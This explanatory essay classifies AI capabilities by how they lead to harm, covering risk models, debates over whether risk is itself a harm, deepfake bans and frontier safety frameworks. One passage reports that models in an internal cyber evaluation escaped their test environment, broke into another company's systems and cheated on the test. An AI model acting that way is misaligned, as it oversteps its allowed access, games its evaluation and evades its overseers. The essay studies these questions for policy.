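# Classifying AI capabilities: harmful in themselves, dangerous in themselves, or risk-increasing

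## Harm, hazard and risk: the distinctions the classification needs

Classifying AI capabilities means sorting the things an AI model can do by how each leads to harm. Developers need such a classification to decide which requests a model should refuse and whether to release it. Legislators need one to decide what to prohibit, regulate or leave alone. No agreed scheme exists, partly because people use "harmful", "dangerous" and "risky" more or less interchangeably, though the words mean different things.

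A single model might be able to produce a sexual image of a real person without their consent, guide a novice through making a pathogen, and work unsupervised for a day, writing and running code. All three abilities raise safety questions, but it would be a mistake to judge them alike. The image wrongs the person shown as soon as it exists. The pathogen guidance hurts nobody until someone acts on it, but it could then kill thousands. A day of unsupervised work is mostly useful, and becomes worrying only in combination with something else, such as passwords to other people's servers or a tendency in the model to break rules. A ban therefore makes sense for the image but would be absurd for the unsupervised work. Waiting for victims before acting might be tolerable for the unsupervised work, but it would be reckless for the pathogen guidance.

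The evidence differs too. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes AI-made intimate imagery as a well-documented harm, though nobody has systematic figures on how common it is. The report has no such record of victims for biological weapons, but it says that several companies added safeguards to models released in 2025 because testing could not rule out that the models would give novices meaningful help.

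### The vocabulary

Engineers who write safety standards distinguished harm, hazard and risk long before anyone applied the terms to AI. ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), usually known as Guide 51, defines harm as injury or damage to people's health, to property or to the environment. A hazard is a "potential source of harm". Risk combines the probability of a harm with its severity, and the probability depends on who comes into contact with the hazard, whether a hazardous event occurs, and whether people can avoid or limit the damage. Disaster planners similarly define risk as a combination of hazard, exposure and vulnerability. For example, a virus in a locked freezer is a hazard, and its risk depends on how many people it could reach (exposure) and how badly it would affect them (vulnerability). A vaccine therefore lowers the risk without changing the hazard.

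The engineers' definition of harm is a little too narrow here. A fake sexual image that its subject has not yet discovered damages neither her health nor her property, but most people would still say its maker has done something to her. Harm therefore has to mean actual injury, loss or violation suffered by someone. With that change, the engineers' terms apply well to AI. A capability is a hazard whether or not anyone ever uses it.

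A capability is something a model can do when someone competently tries to get it to. Results vary a great deal with prompts, tools, time and the user's skill, so a careless tester's failed attempt proves little. A propensity is what a model tends to do without being pushed. Alignment, the tendency of a model to use its abilities as people intend, is a propensity. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a 2026 guide from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes two ways capability and propensity can diverge. An obedient model can help a malicious user do something terrible, and a model can break rules while trying to be helpful but lack the skill to do much damage.

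Capability and propensity can also combine. On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models in an internal cybersecurity evaluation had escaped their isolated test environment, reached the internet and compromised systems at another AI company, Hugging Face, where they obtained information that helped them cheat on the test. The break-in required both the capability to find and exploit vulnerabilities and the propensity to use that skill on an outsider's servers for the sake of a test result.

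A safeguard is any measure that lowers the risk from a capability. ISO/IEC rank these measures in order of priority: safe design, then guards and protective devices, then information for the user. Design comes first because guards fail and people ignore instructions, while design features tend to keep working. For AI, leaving a dangerous ability out of the model would count as safe design. Training the model to refuse, monitoring its use and restricting access are guards, and a usage policy is information. How well the guards work depends partly on who has the model's weights, the numbers learned in training that determine how it responds. Anyone with a copy can run the model and modify it, including its refusals, so publishing the weights is a separate decision.

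Dual-use means usable for both legitimate and harmful ends. Nearly every capability people worry about is dual-use, so the label alone does little to help classify them.

### Three classes, and why a capability can move between them

A capability is harmful in itself if using it as intended is already the harm. The sexual image is an example, and bans on tools made to produce such images target this kind of capability. A capability is dangerous in itself if it supplies the means of severe harm, so that a user needs little more than the decision to use it. Pathogen guidance would qualify if it guided a novice through the whole process. A capability is risk-increasing if it raises the probability or size of a harm only in combination with other capabilities, propensities, access or weak defences. The ability to work unsupervised for a day is an example.

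These are working definitions, and no standard sets them. Guide 51 defines hazards but doesn't divide them into kinds. The glossary by Bengio and colleagues defines risk factors as conditions that make harm more likely or more severe, but it has no entry for the other two classes. CSIS calls a capability dangerous when it "materially weakens a constraint in a credible pathway to harm". This test is sensible but broad. Most capabilities that pass it would count as risk-increasing here, because weakening one constraint can leave many others in place.

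How many barriers remain depends on the setting. CSIS describes the path to a harmful outcome as a ladder leading up to a gate. Each actor already has some rungs, such as money, training, materials or a laboratory, and AI adds some of the missing ones. An explanation of uranium enrichment adds a rung for a state that owns centrifuges, but it brings someone without centrifuges or fissile material hardly any closer to the gate. The same text from the same model can therefore be nearly harmless when one person has it and be the last thing another person needs to cause harm, so a class label is incomplete if it omits the actor and the setting.

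A capability can change class without any change in the model, as pathogen guidance shows. If companies that synthesise DNA check every order for dangerous sequences, a novice with excellent guidance still can't get the DNA he needs, and the capability is risk-increasing. If the checks lapse, or he finds a supplier who makes none, he has fewer obstacles left and the same guidance may become dangerous in itself. Such defences need upkeep. According to CSIS, an update of the American framework for screening DNA orders was due in August 2025 and was still unfinished in 2026. Tools and access also affect how to classify the ability to do a day's work unsupervised. An agent that can only read documents poses a different problem from one that can send payments or log in to a hospital's network.

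The image is the exception. Whether its use is harmful depends on consent, but once the description of the ability includes the lack of consent, better outside defences can make the intended use less frequent but not harmless.

### Putting numbers on risk

Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, object that developers' safety frameworks set thresholds for capabilities, which are only the source of risk, and none for the risk itself. Their own method multiplies how often a harmful sequence of events starts, how likely it is to run to the end, and how much damage results. A simple version for deliberate misuse is:

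*expected yearly harm = people with intent × share who attempt × chance of success × severity*

Murray and colleagues count attempts per actor per year, so a persistent attacker counts several times. If each attacker makes only one attempt a year, the two versions give the same result.

The numbers in this example are invented to show the arithmetic. Suppose 1,000 people want to cause a mass-casualty attack, 1% of them try in a given year, each attempt has a 0.1% chance of success, and a successful attack kills 10,000 people. That makes 10 attempts, 0.01 successes and 100 expected deaths a year. Most years would have no deaths, and one attack would succeed per century on average. If a model raises the chance of success to 0.5%, expected deaths rise to 500 a year. If the model also makes the project look feasible to more people, so that attempts double, expected deaths rise to 1,000 a year,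 or one successful attack every ten years on average.

The chance that an attack succeeds is the product of the chances of success at each step. Suppose an attack needs five steps and the attacker has a 25% chance at each, given that he has managed the ones before. His overall chance is 0.25 to the fifth power, or about 0.1%, the figure used above. A model that makes one step certain raises this to about 0.4%, and one that makes two steps certain raises it to about 1.6%, sixteen times the starting value. An evaluator who tested the two skills separately would see two fourfold increases and might judge both acceptable. Murray and colleagues warn about this case, in which a capability is below the level of concern alone but above it when combined with others.

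The three classes differ in which factors of the formula determine the total. If a capability is harmful in itself, every completed use does harm, so the total depends only on how many people use it and how bad each case is. If it is dangerous in itself, the chance of success is so high that little besides the shortage of willing people limits the total. A risk-increasing capability changes one factor, and whether that change matters depends on the size of the others.

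Real inputs are much harder to find. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to nine kinds of cyberattack, measuring harm as yearly economic damage. In seven of the nine, the estimated risk was higher with then-current AI than with little or no AI use. AI affected the number of attackers, the number of attempts, the success rate and the damage per attack, and no single factor drove the increase. When nine cybersecurity experts estimated the inputs for one scenario, they disagreed far more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities. The researchers advise against using their exact figures for decisions, which seems right. The formula is useful because people have to say which factor they disagree about. It also needs a baseline, because only the increase over what people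 could do anyway (the marginal risk) is attributable to the model.

### Is imposing a risk already a harm?

Suppose a release raises expected deaths from 100 to 500, but no attack ever happens. Did the developer harm anyone? Philosophers of law have argued about the general question for over twenty years. Bowen (2022), in *‘But You Could Have Hurt Me!’*, starts with a case of Russian roulette in which Shooter sneaks up on her sleeping housemate, Target, and pulls the trigger once, but no bullet fires. Assume Target never finds out, so the case involves no fear or lost sleep.

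Claire Finkelstein argued in a 2003 article, "Is Risk a Harm?", that people like Target are harmed. As Bowen reports the argument, people desire not to be at risk, and frustrating a desire leaves a person worse off. Bowen replies that we want to avoid risk only because we want to avoid injury, and that satisfying or frustrating such a derivative desire makes no one better or worse off. If a man hopes for snow because he wants to ski, but stays at home when it snows, the snow has done him no good. Bowen concedes that some people may hate risk for its own sake, but it would be strange if the roulette harmed them and not an ordinary person who simply wants to stay alive.

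Bowen also has an argument that does not depend on why risk is supposed to be harmful. Suppose an electric shock does 100 units of harm. Ann faces a 50% chance of it, Ben faces a 25% chance, and both get the shock. If risk is a harm in proportion to its size, Ann's total is 150 and Ben's is 125, though surely they have suffered equally. Finkelstein answers that the shock "absorbs" the harm of the risk, leaving both at 100. But without the shock Ann would have been at 50 and Ben at 25, so the same shock makes Ann worse off by 50 and Ben by 75. Defenders of the view still have to explain this difference.

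Others have looked for a better basis than desire. John Oberdiek, whose view Bowen also discusses, compares imposing a risk to laying a trap, because even a trap nobody steps in takes away the option of walking there safely. Bowen objects that this cannot explain why imposing a risk on a baby is wrong, since a baby has no such choices to lose. Placani (2016), in *When the Risk of Harm Harms*, limits the claim to risks that someone imposes intentionally and without consent, which can set back a person's interest in dignity. This account may not cover a developer who knows of a risk but does not intend it. Zhou, in *Undesirably risky affairs*, defends the desire-based account, while granting that the dominant view is against it.

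Rowe (2021), in *Can a risk of harm itself be a harm?*, takes the dominant view that a risk cannot interfere with anyone's interests. In one of Rowe's cases, a lottery machine fires a gun at Adam if it draws ball 13 out of twenty. If a perfect predictor already knew that another ball would come up, someone looking after Adam's interests who was aware of the prediction would pay nothing to remove the risk, which is hard to reconcile with the risk being a harm to him. Stefánsson, in *How a pure risk of harm can itself be a harm*, answers that the true risk is whatever an ideal reasoner with all the relevant facts would believe it to be. If perfect prediction is possible, that reasoner puts the chance of ball 13 at zero and Adam was never at risk. Otherwise, the risk is as real as a temperature and can set back his interest in safety. This answer is consistent, but it would make whether a developer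 has harmed the public depend on how predictable its users are in principle, which no court could find out.

The two camps agree more about which conduct is wrong than about why. Rowe allows that imposing a risk can be wrong without being a harm. Bowen suggests that people have a right to be safe from injury as well as a right not to be injured, and that Shooter therefore violates Target's right even though no bullet fired. Whether risk is itself a harm matters most for liability. Adar and Perry (2023), in *Negligence Without Harm*, note that courts and scholars often treat actual harm as a general requirement of tort law, the law of compensation for civil wrongs. Adler (2003), in *Risk, Death and Harm*, argues that imposing a risk in the statistical sense should be neither a tort nor a crime if those require harm.

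With the invented figures, 400 extra expected deaths a year in a country of 100 million give each inhabitant a 1 in 250,000 yearly chance of being killed. If risk is a harm, the release has harmed all 100 million very slightly, and each might in theory have a claim to compensation. If it is not, nobody has a claim until an attack happens, and any earlier action has to come from regulation. Joel Feinberg's principle, which Bowen cites, supports such regulation. It holds that preventing harm to others counts in favour of a criminal law, and a rule against a risky release can prevent harm even if the risk itself harms nobody. Such a rule is harder to defend on a stricter reading of John Stuart Mill, which permits restrictions only on what would actually have harmed others.

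### Doing harm and enabling it

These distinctions don't settle how much responsibility a developer bears for an eventual attack. Someone who pushes a stranger off a jetty does harm, while the person who unlocked the gate to the jetty enabled it, because the pusher's choice came in between. Most people judge doing harm more severely than enabling it, but few would excuse someone who unlocked the gate knowing what the pusher intended.

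If enabling harm is as bad as doing it, a developer whose model only helps an attacker is responsible for all the deaths that its help made possible. If enabling is less bad, the attacker bears most of the blame, and the developer's share depends on what it could have foreseen and reasonably prevented. Product safety takes something like the second view. ISO/IEC require people who draft standards to allow for "reasonably foreseeable misuse", meaning unintended use that results from readily predictable human behaviour. Their examples of users are children, the elderly and people with disabilities, so applying the phrase to a would-be mass murderer needs some justification. This is easier to justify when the developer's own tests have indicated that such misuse is possible.

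If we take the mildest answer to each question, a developer that releases pathogen guidance has harmed nobody before an attack, and has only enabled the attack if one occurs. It may still have acted wrongly, by ignoring a foreseeable misuse or by leaving people less safe than they had a right to be. The developer has a weaker case for saying it only enabled harm with the other two abilities. When a user requests a sexual image of a classmate, the developer's system makes the picture itself. When a model working unsupervised breaks into a company's servers, as happened in July 2026, there may be no malicious user for the developer to blame.

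## Tools whose intended use is the harm

Governments banned tools based on their purpose long before AI models existed. Such a ban requires someone to establish what a tool is for, and makers rarely admit to a criminal purpose. Treaty drafters and courts have therefore developed several tests for determining a tool's purpose. These tests work well for tools with a single harmful use, such as a gas shell or a program that only breaks into computers. They work less well for a general-purpose model, because people use it for many different purposes.

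### Purpose and lists in the Chemical Weapons Convention

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, bans making, stockpiling and using chemical weapons. It could not simply ban poisons, because industry depends on them. Chlorine, which killed soldiers in the First World War, is now used to disinfect drinking water. The treaty text published by the OPCW, which oversees the convention, therefore defines a toxic chemical as a weapon "except where intended for purposes not prohibited under this Convention". The exception applies only if "the types and quantities are consistent with such purposes". Lawyers call this the general purpose criterion. Permitted purposes include industry, farming, medicine, research and protection against chemical weapons.

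The condition about types and quantities lets inspectors check a claimed purpose against something they can count. A few tonnes of chlorine at a waterworks is consistent with treating water, but chlorine cylinders loaded onto air force helicopters are not, whatever the air force claims. In 2021 the organisation's investigators found reasonable grounds to believe that a Syrian air force helicopter had dropped chlorine on the town of Saraqib in 2018. The rule for munitions is stricter. A shell counts as a chemical weapon if its makers "specifically designed" it to do harm by releasing poison, regardless of what its owner intends.

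The treaty also ranks chemicals in three lists, called schedules, by the risk they pose and how much legitimate use they have. Schedule 1 is for high-risk chemicals with little or no peaceful use, such as sarin, and a country may hold no more than one tonne of them in total. Schedule 2 is for chemicals that pose a significant risk but that industry doesn't make in large commercial quantities, such as thiodiglycol, which is used to make both mustard gas and some inks. Schedule 3 covers chemicals that industry does make in bulk, such as phosgene, which was once a battlefield gas and is now used to make plastics. A plant has to declare its phosgene only if it makes more than 30 tonnes a year.

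The Chemical Weapons Convention bans chemicals based on their intended purpose, while its schedules, which list specific chemicals, mostly determine how closely inspectors watch them. A listed chemical is therefore not necessarily a weapon, and an unlisted one can still be illegal. The nerve agent that poisoned Sergei Skripal and his daughter in Salisbury in 2018 was a Novichok, a family that no schedule then named. It was still a chemical weapon because of what the attackers meant to do with it. The treaty's members added Novichoks to Schedule 1 the following year. The purpose rule can't go out of date, but inspectors need the schedules to decide which factories to visit, even though the lists lag behind the development of new chemicals.

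In AI, the purpose rule can be applied to a user, or to a company that builds a model for a single job, but not to a general model that no one has used yet. Usage logs are a rough counterpart to types and quantities, since the purpose is clear when an account uploads photographs of 300 different women and asks for each to be undressed. But only a provider that runs the model itself has such logs. The scheduling method is easier to apply, because ranking abilities by risk and legitimate use doesn't require knowing anyone's intentions. However, it identifies hazards that need watching, and most of those are not tools whose use is already the harm.

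### "Primarily designed" and "substantial non-infringing uses"

Article 6 of the Budapest Convention on Cybercrime, a Council of Europe treaty of 2001, applies a similar idea to software. Member countries must criminalise making or distributing a program "designed or adapted primarily" for offences such as illegal access to computers, if the person intends it to be used for such an offence. According to the convention's explanatory report, the drafters considered covering only devices designed exclusively for crime, but thought exclusive design would be nearly impossible to prove. They also rejected covering every device a criminal might use, because guilt would then have depended on intent alone, and chose "primarily" as a compromise. The article exempts authorised security testing.

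No general model is primarily designed for crime, so the original release passes this test. The word "adapted" matters more, because it covers modified copies. If someone retrains a copy of a general image model on abusive pictures until it produces little else, that copy has been "primarily adapted" for crime and fails the test.

American copyright law is much easier for a product's maker to satisfy. Universal and Disney sued Sony because people were taping films on its Betamax video recorders. In *Sony v. Universal* (1984) the Supreme Court ruled for Sony by five votes to four, holding that a product can lawfully be sold if it is merely "capable of substantial noninfringing uses". Most owners taped programmes to watch later, which the majority considered fair use. In *MGM v. Grokster* (2005) the Court added that a company is liable if it distributes a product to promote infringement, as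 its advertising might show. Failing to build in filters would not by itself make the company liable if the product had substantial lawful uses.

Every general model has substantial lawful uses, so the Sony test would clear all of them. That result is sensible for products like video recorders, but both tests depend on the range of uses and not on the amount of harm. Suppose, hypothetically, that an undressing app makes 100,000 images a year, all without consent, and a general model makes a billion, of which one in a thousand is abusive. The model produces a million abusive images, ten times as many as the app, but passes both tests because 99.9% of its output is lawful. Entrevue's *Sexual Deepfakes* (2026) reports a real case in which Grok, the general chatbot built into the social network X, contributed to millions of sexual images of people who had not consented, some of them minors.

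### The European ban

The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a regulation amending the AI Act, includes a ban that deals with both kinds of product. The European Commission had not proposed a ban. According to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, by the law firm Cuatrecasas, the Council, which represents the member states, added one in its negotiating position of March 2026, and Parliament put forward its own version at the same time.

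The final wording, which the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces from the Official Journal, prohibits selling, supplying or using an AI system that makes or alters realistic material showing "an identifiable natural person's intimate parts", or showing that person in sexually explicit activities, without that person's "freely-given, specific, informed, unambiguous and explicit consent". A parallel clause covers child sexual abuse material, regardless of consent. That clause exempts anyone with a "without right" defence in national law, such as police investigating a crime, and the recitals (the explanatory preamble) extend the exemption to people testing whether a system complies.

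Alone, those clauses would cover almost every capable image model, so a further paragraph limits them. A provider breaks the ban if making such material is the system's "intended purpose", or if the material is "a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" that takes no significant technical modification and the system lacks "reasonable and adequate technical safety measures and other safeguards" to prevent it reliably and to correct reported misuse. Deployers, who use a system for more than personal, non-professional purposes, break the ban only if they use it in order to make the prohibited material.

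The recitals exclude several things from the ban on intimate material: cartoonish pictures, nudes that show no identifiable person, medical images, edits that merely brighten an existing photograph or change its background, and partly nude pictures that reveal no intimate parts. UA.News' *EU ban on sexualized deepfakes takes effect*, citing Politico, mentions a fake picture of the Swedish deputy prime minister in a bikini among the Grok images that caused the outrage behind the ban, but the last exclusion means the ban probably doesn't cover it.

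The AI Act's ban on non-consensual AI-generated nudes has applied since 2 December 2026. *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026) gives the maximum fine as €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized firms, the lower figure applies, so an app business with a turnover of €1 million would risk at most €70,000. National authorities and the EU's AI Office share enforcement. According to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026), the Commission asked Google, Apple and Meta on the first day what they were doing about undressing apps on their services, and it is taking comments on draft guidelines until 8 January 2027. UA.News reports that on the day the ban took effect, nine of the ten most popular undressing websites in the EU were still reachable, and Austria, Belgium and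 Croatia had yet to appoint a regulator.

### The British offences

Section 99 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* makes it a criminal offence in Britain to make, adapt or supply "a thing" for use as a generator of "purported intimate images", which are fakes that look like real photographs or films. A thing can be a program, electronic information or a service, so the definition is wide enough to cover a file of model weights. The test is whether "a reasonable person (having regard to all the circumstances)" would consider the thing to be for that use, so the maker's account of its purpose is not decisive. Consent is relevant only as part of a defence, which requires the accused to prove that they "took all reasonable steps" to prevent use without the depicted person's consent. The section has been in force since 29 June 2026, and the maximum sentence is three years.

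Section 72 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* criminalises making, adapting, possessing or supplying a thing "for use for creating, or facilitating the creation of" child sexual abuse images. The maximum sentence is five years, and taking reasonable steps is no defence. People who possess or supply such a thing, but not those who make one, can escape conviction by proving that they neither knew nor had cause to suspect what it was. The section exempts police work, the intelligence services, the regulator Ofcom and internet companies that merely carry the data. It was not yet in force in the version of the Act dated 25 August 2026.

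Both sections are stricter than the Budapest wording because they omit "primarily", but they still depend on what a thing is for. Parallel Parliament's *Report (2nd Day)* (2026) records a House of Lords amendment, moved on 2 March 2026, that would have gone further. It would have required online services, including generative AI, to assess how likely people were to create child abuse images with them and to report any risk they found. Section 72 as enacted contains no such duty.

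### An undressing app and a general image model

Suppose one company sells an app that turns photographs of clothed people into nudes. Another offers a general image model for advertising, film and illustration, and users discover that they can get the same nudes from it by phrasing a request a certain way. The wrong done to the people in the pictures is the same in both cases.

Under EU law, the app's intended purpose decides the case. The AI Act defines that purpose by the provider's instructions, sales material and technical documents, so an advertisement promising to undress anyone is evidence against the app. Filters wouldn't make the app lawful unless they dealt with consent. According to the recitals of the EU text, a system meant for intimate images should be able to collect and demonstrate the consent of the person shown, which an app that accepts any uploaded photograph cannot do.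 Rebranding the app as a figure-drawing aid may avoid the rule on intended purpose, but the rule on foreseeable outcomes still applies.

The general model's provider may keep selling it, but must find out whether ordinary users can repeatedly obtain such images. If they can, the provider needs safeguards. Safeguards suggested in the recitals include cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, filtering outputs and detecting abuse. These are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the outcome or sufficiently reduce its likelihood. Once users are sharing a phrase that gets round the filter, the provider has to respond. A single freak output would not put the provider in breach, because the outcome has to be reproducible.

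In Britain the app's maker commits an offence under section 99 unless it can prove the reasonable-steps defence. The general model's provider probably doesn't, since a reasonable person would not say that it made its illustration tool to generate fake nudes. Section 99 therefore does not directly require that provider to install safeguards, although a court could presumably consider a "spicy" mode or months of ignored complaints. The EU rule is better suited to general models because it applies even when nobody can show a bad purpose.

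Neither law makes the provider responsible for everything. A boy who runs a classmate's photograph through the app at home is not a deployer under the AI Act, so the ban on use doesn't apply to him, and his conduct has to be dealt with under ordinary criminal law.

### The objection that technology is neutral

Some would say that it is a mistake to judge the tool at all. Joseph Pitt, in *"Guns Don't Kill, People Kill"* (2014), argues that values belong to people and that nobody can point to a value in a blueprint. On this view, an image model is a large file of numbers, and the law should punish the boy for wronging his classmate and not regulate the file.

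Pitt's objection that objects have no values has some force against the way politicians talk about these bans. Sergey Lagodinsky, a Green member of the European Parliament who helped draft the EU rule, told Entrevue that "instead of reprimanding platforms, we should tackle the technology behind it and ban it". The regulation is more careful. Its recitals state that the ban "should not prevent providers from developing the technical capabilities" to generate images, and it prohibits only things that people do, namely selling, supplying and using. Someone who agrees with Pitt can still blame the person who chose to sell this tool.

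Design is one reason to blame the seller. In *Do Artifacts Have Politics?* (1980), Langdon Winner described a mechanical tomato harvester that suited large farms and helped drive thousands of small growers out of business, though nobody had plotted against them. Designers make some results easy and others hard, whatever they intend. The app's design and its makers' intention are almost the same. It turns a picture of a clothed person into a nude image, and its makers chose not to ask whether that person agreed.

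The other reason, foreseeability, is the one that applies to the general model. Before release, a provider may not know that its model will undress people in photos. Once its own testers or a newspaper have shown that it will, the provider knows what will happen if it keeps offering the model unchanged. That knowledge justifies a duty to take precautions but not a ban, because most people who ask a model for images of human bodies want something lawful, and filters strict enough to stop every abuser would also block surgeons and life-drawing teachers. The neutrality argument therefore holds for the skill of drawing realistic bodies, but not for a product whose only use is to undress people.

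### How little of a general model falls in this class

The EU and UK bans cover only two of the things a general model can produce: realistic intimate images of identifiable people who have not consented, and child sexual abuse material. The first counts as harmful in itself only because its description includes the lack of consent, since the broader ability to generate realistic nudes is also useful for anatomy lessons and consenting adults.

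The second output fits the class imperfectly. If an abuse image shows a real child, that child has already been violated. But a wholly synthetic image may show nobody who exists, and in its recitals the European Union defends banning such images partly because they risk "normalising, amplifying and perpetuating sexual violence against children". That may be a good reason for a ban, but it concerns later harm to other children, which counts as risk under the definitions used here.

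Other candidates don't qualify because their output alone doesn't complete the harm. The AI Act also bans certain kinds of social scoring, in which an authority or company treats people badly because of a score for their behaviour. A language model could easily compute such scores, but they harm nobody until someone acts on them. A forged voice message causes harm when it deceives a listener, and a defamatory article when someone reads it. Instructions for a nerve agent, like the pathogen guidance, harm nobody until someone follows them.

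## Criteria for calling a capability dangerous in itself

Instructions for making a nerve agent have some lawful readers, such as designers of gas masks and antidotes, so a test based on purpose does not single out those instructions. The same is true of most capabilities that could cause a catastrophe. Biologists, and later AI developers, therefore considered what harm someone could do with a capability. They first listed specific dangers and later wrote general criteria, which can also cover dangers nobody has listed yet.

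### From experiments of concern to dangerous capabilities

In 2004 a committee of the US National Research Council, chaired by the geneticist Gerald Fink, named seven "experiments of concern". These would make a vaccine ineffective, make a pathogen resistant to drugs, make it more virulent, help it spread, change which species it infects, help it escape detection, or turn a germ or toxin into a weapon. The committee wanted informed scientists to discuss such an experiment before anyone did it or published the details. It did not propose a ban, since a laboratory may need a drug-resistant strain to develop a better drug. The US government's 2012 policy on dual-use research listed seven similar effects but covered only work on fifteen pathogens and toxins. The government broadened the policy in 2024, and in May 2025 the president ordered officials to revise or replace the new version.

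A committee can review a biologist's proposal to make a virus spread faster before the work starts, but AI developers often can't foresee what a model will be able to do. In *Model evaluation for extreme risks*, Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues (2023) therefore argued that developers should test for dangerous capabilities during training and before release. The paper, written by 21 people, including staff of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, helped bring the term "dangerous capabilities" into AI policy.

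"Model evaluation for extreme risks" lists nine dangerous capabilities: cyber-offence, deception, persuasion and manipulation, political strategy, acquiring weapons, long-horizon planning, AI development, situational awareness (for example, telling a test from real use) and self-proliferation (escaping the developer's control and running copies elsewhere). It leaves out skills that are useful for almost everything, such as browsing the web, although an attacker would need those too.

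Shevlane and colleagues also proposed testing capability and propensity separately, and called the propensity tests alignment evaluations. Their rule of thumb was to treat a model as highly dangerous if its capabilities would be enough to cause extreme harm, assuming that someone misuses it or that it is misaligned. Under this rule, a model that is friendly in testing is no less dangerous, though its friendliness may be a reason to think the danger is under control.

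The rule is close to the working definition of "dangerous in itself" because both concern what happens once the decision to do harm has been made. But the rule applies to all of a model's capabilities together, while the list names them one at a time. Some of the nine would not qualify alone. Long-horizon planning does no harm unless the planner also has some means of doing damage, whereas actionable instructions for a biological weapon are such a means. Shevlane and colleagues expected the riskiest scenarios to combine several capabilities, and noted that the user or hired workers could supply a skill the model lacked.

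### OpenAI's five criteria

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is the company's policy on AI capabilities that could cause severe harm. The company tracks a capability if the risk it creates is plausible, measurable, severe, net new, and either instantaneous or irremediable. The risk must meet all five criteria.

A risk is plausible if OpenAI can identify a causal path from the capability to a severe harm. This requires a threat model, which states how an actor could use the capability to cause a specific harm. For example, someone with basic training in biology uses an AI model to solve laboratory problems, produces a known pathogen and releases it. Testers can work out from this which skills to examine. A statement like "terrorists might use AI" is too vague to be a threat model.

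A capability is measurable if OpenAI can build or adopt tests whose results closely track the potential for severe harm. For biological weapons, the company tests whether a model can supply critical information at five stages, from the initial idea to the release of the agent. A high score on general biology questions would be weaker evidence, because many people who know the textbook answer could not carry out the work.

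OpenAI's framework defines "severe" harm as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars. NotPetya, a 2017 cyberattack that spread through companies around the world, would fall far below the threshold, with damage usually estimated at about $10 billion.

A risk is net new if existing tools could not have produced the outcome without frontier AI. OpenAI gives the tools of 2021 as an example of a baseline. A fixed date prevents a developer from comparing each model only with the slightly weaker one before it. The criterion also covers who can bring about the outcome, on what scale and at what cost, so the weapon doesn't have to be new. For example, governments could make anthrax weapons long before 2021, but a chatbot that enables a novice to make them creates a net new risk.

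Severe harm meets the last criterion if people feel it immediately, as they would if an attack shut down a power grid, or if it unfolds later but no feasible measure can stop it, as with a new pathogen that has no vaccine. A slow harm that society can correct along the way does not meet this criterion, however large it becomes.

OpenAI judges that three areas meet the criteria: biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, meaning the ability to speed up AI research. In August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* that it would revise the framework, with an emphasis on safeguards during training.

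The criteria have two weaknesses as a definition of danger. "Plausible" and "severe" largely repeat each other, since one requires a path to severe harm and the other a plausible threat model that ends in it. More importantly, none of the five measures how much an attacker would still have to do without the model's help. OpenAI covers that separately by describing levels of ability within each area. Its lower level for biology is meaningful help that enables a "novice", someone with a basic relevant technical background, to create a known threat. A capability at that level comes close to being dangerous in itself because the novice contributes so little. The criteria alone identify only an area where such a capability might appear.

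### How Meta and Google choose

OpenAI acknowledges that Meta's framework partly inspired its own criteria. Meta originally set its thresholds by whether a model would "uniquely enable" a scenario that could end in catastrophe. In *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026), Meta announced a replacement, the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, in which the main test is whether a model could "substantially contribute" to such a scenario. The new framework uses "uniquely enable" only to define the highest risk level.

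If a group could get the help it needs for an attack from either a model or, at great expense, a retired weapons chemist, the model does not uniquely enable the attack. It may still contribute substantially by making the attack much cheaper. The new wording covers such cases, but it is also less selective, because a model can contribute substantially to a project that still needs money, equipment and several other skills.

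Meta starts from the catastrophic outcomes it wants to prevent, reasoning that these change less than the capabilities of any particular model. It then identifies the scenarios that could lead to each outcome and the capabilities each scenario requires. Its framework includes an outcome if it is plausible, catastrophic, net new, and instantaneous or irremediable. Meta counts a risk as plausible only if it can define a scenario that testers can simulate. This has much the same effect as a separate "measurable" criterion, which the framework lacks.

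Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (version 3.1, 2026) also starts from severe harm. It identifies the main foreseeable paths by which a model could cause such harm, then defines a "critical capability level" as the minimum set of capabilities the model would need to do so. For cyberattacks, a model reaches this level when its help with high-impact attacks is enough to add expected harm "at severe scale", compared with a world without generative AI. The phrase "expected harm" makes probability part of the definition, while OpenAI's criteria mention only what is plausible.

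Of the three methods, Google's comes closest to identifying capabilities that are dangerous in themselves, because it defines a minimum set of capabilities that is supposed to be enough to cause the harm. But that minimum depends on what Google assumes about the attacker. Its level for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons refers to "low to medium resourced actors", so a model might reach this level if the attacker is assumed to be a small laboratory, but not a teenager with no equipment.

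### Applying the criteria to three capabilities

The table applies OpenAI's wording to three capabilities: helping novices with biological weapons, finding software vulnerabilities, and persuading people. The verdicts on the last two are debatable.

| Criterion | Biological help for novices | Vulnerability discovery | Persuasion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plausible | Yes: a novice makes and releases a known pathogen | Yes, if someone turns the flaw into an attack | Yes: cheap, tailored propaganda or fraud |
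| Measurable | Partly: tests of knowledge and problem-solving stand in for a real attempt | Yes: testers can count flaws and working attacks | Partly: trials can measure changed opinions, but not their effects on a country |
| Severe | Yes: an outbreak could kill thousands | Depends on which systems have the flaw | Doubtful: a manipulated election need not kill anyone or destroy wealth |
| Net new | Yes, if novices could not do it with the tools of 2021 | In speed and cost, since experts already found flaws in 2021 | In cost and scale, since people already persuade each other |
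| Instantaneous or irremediable | Yes: nobody can recall a spreading pathogen | Partly: a patch closes the flaw but does not undo an attack | Mostly no: opinions change slowly and opponents can reply |

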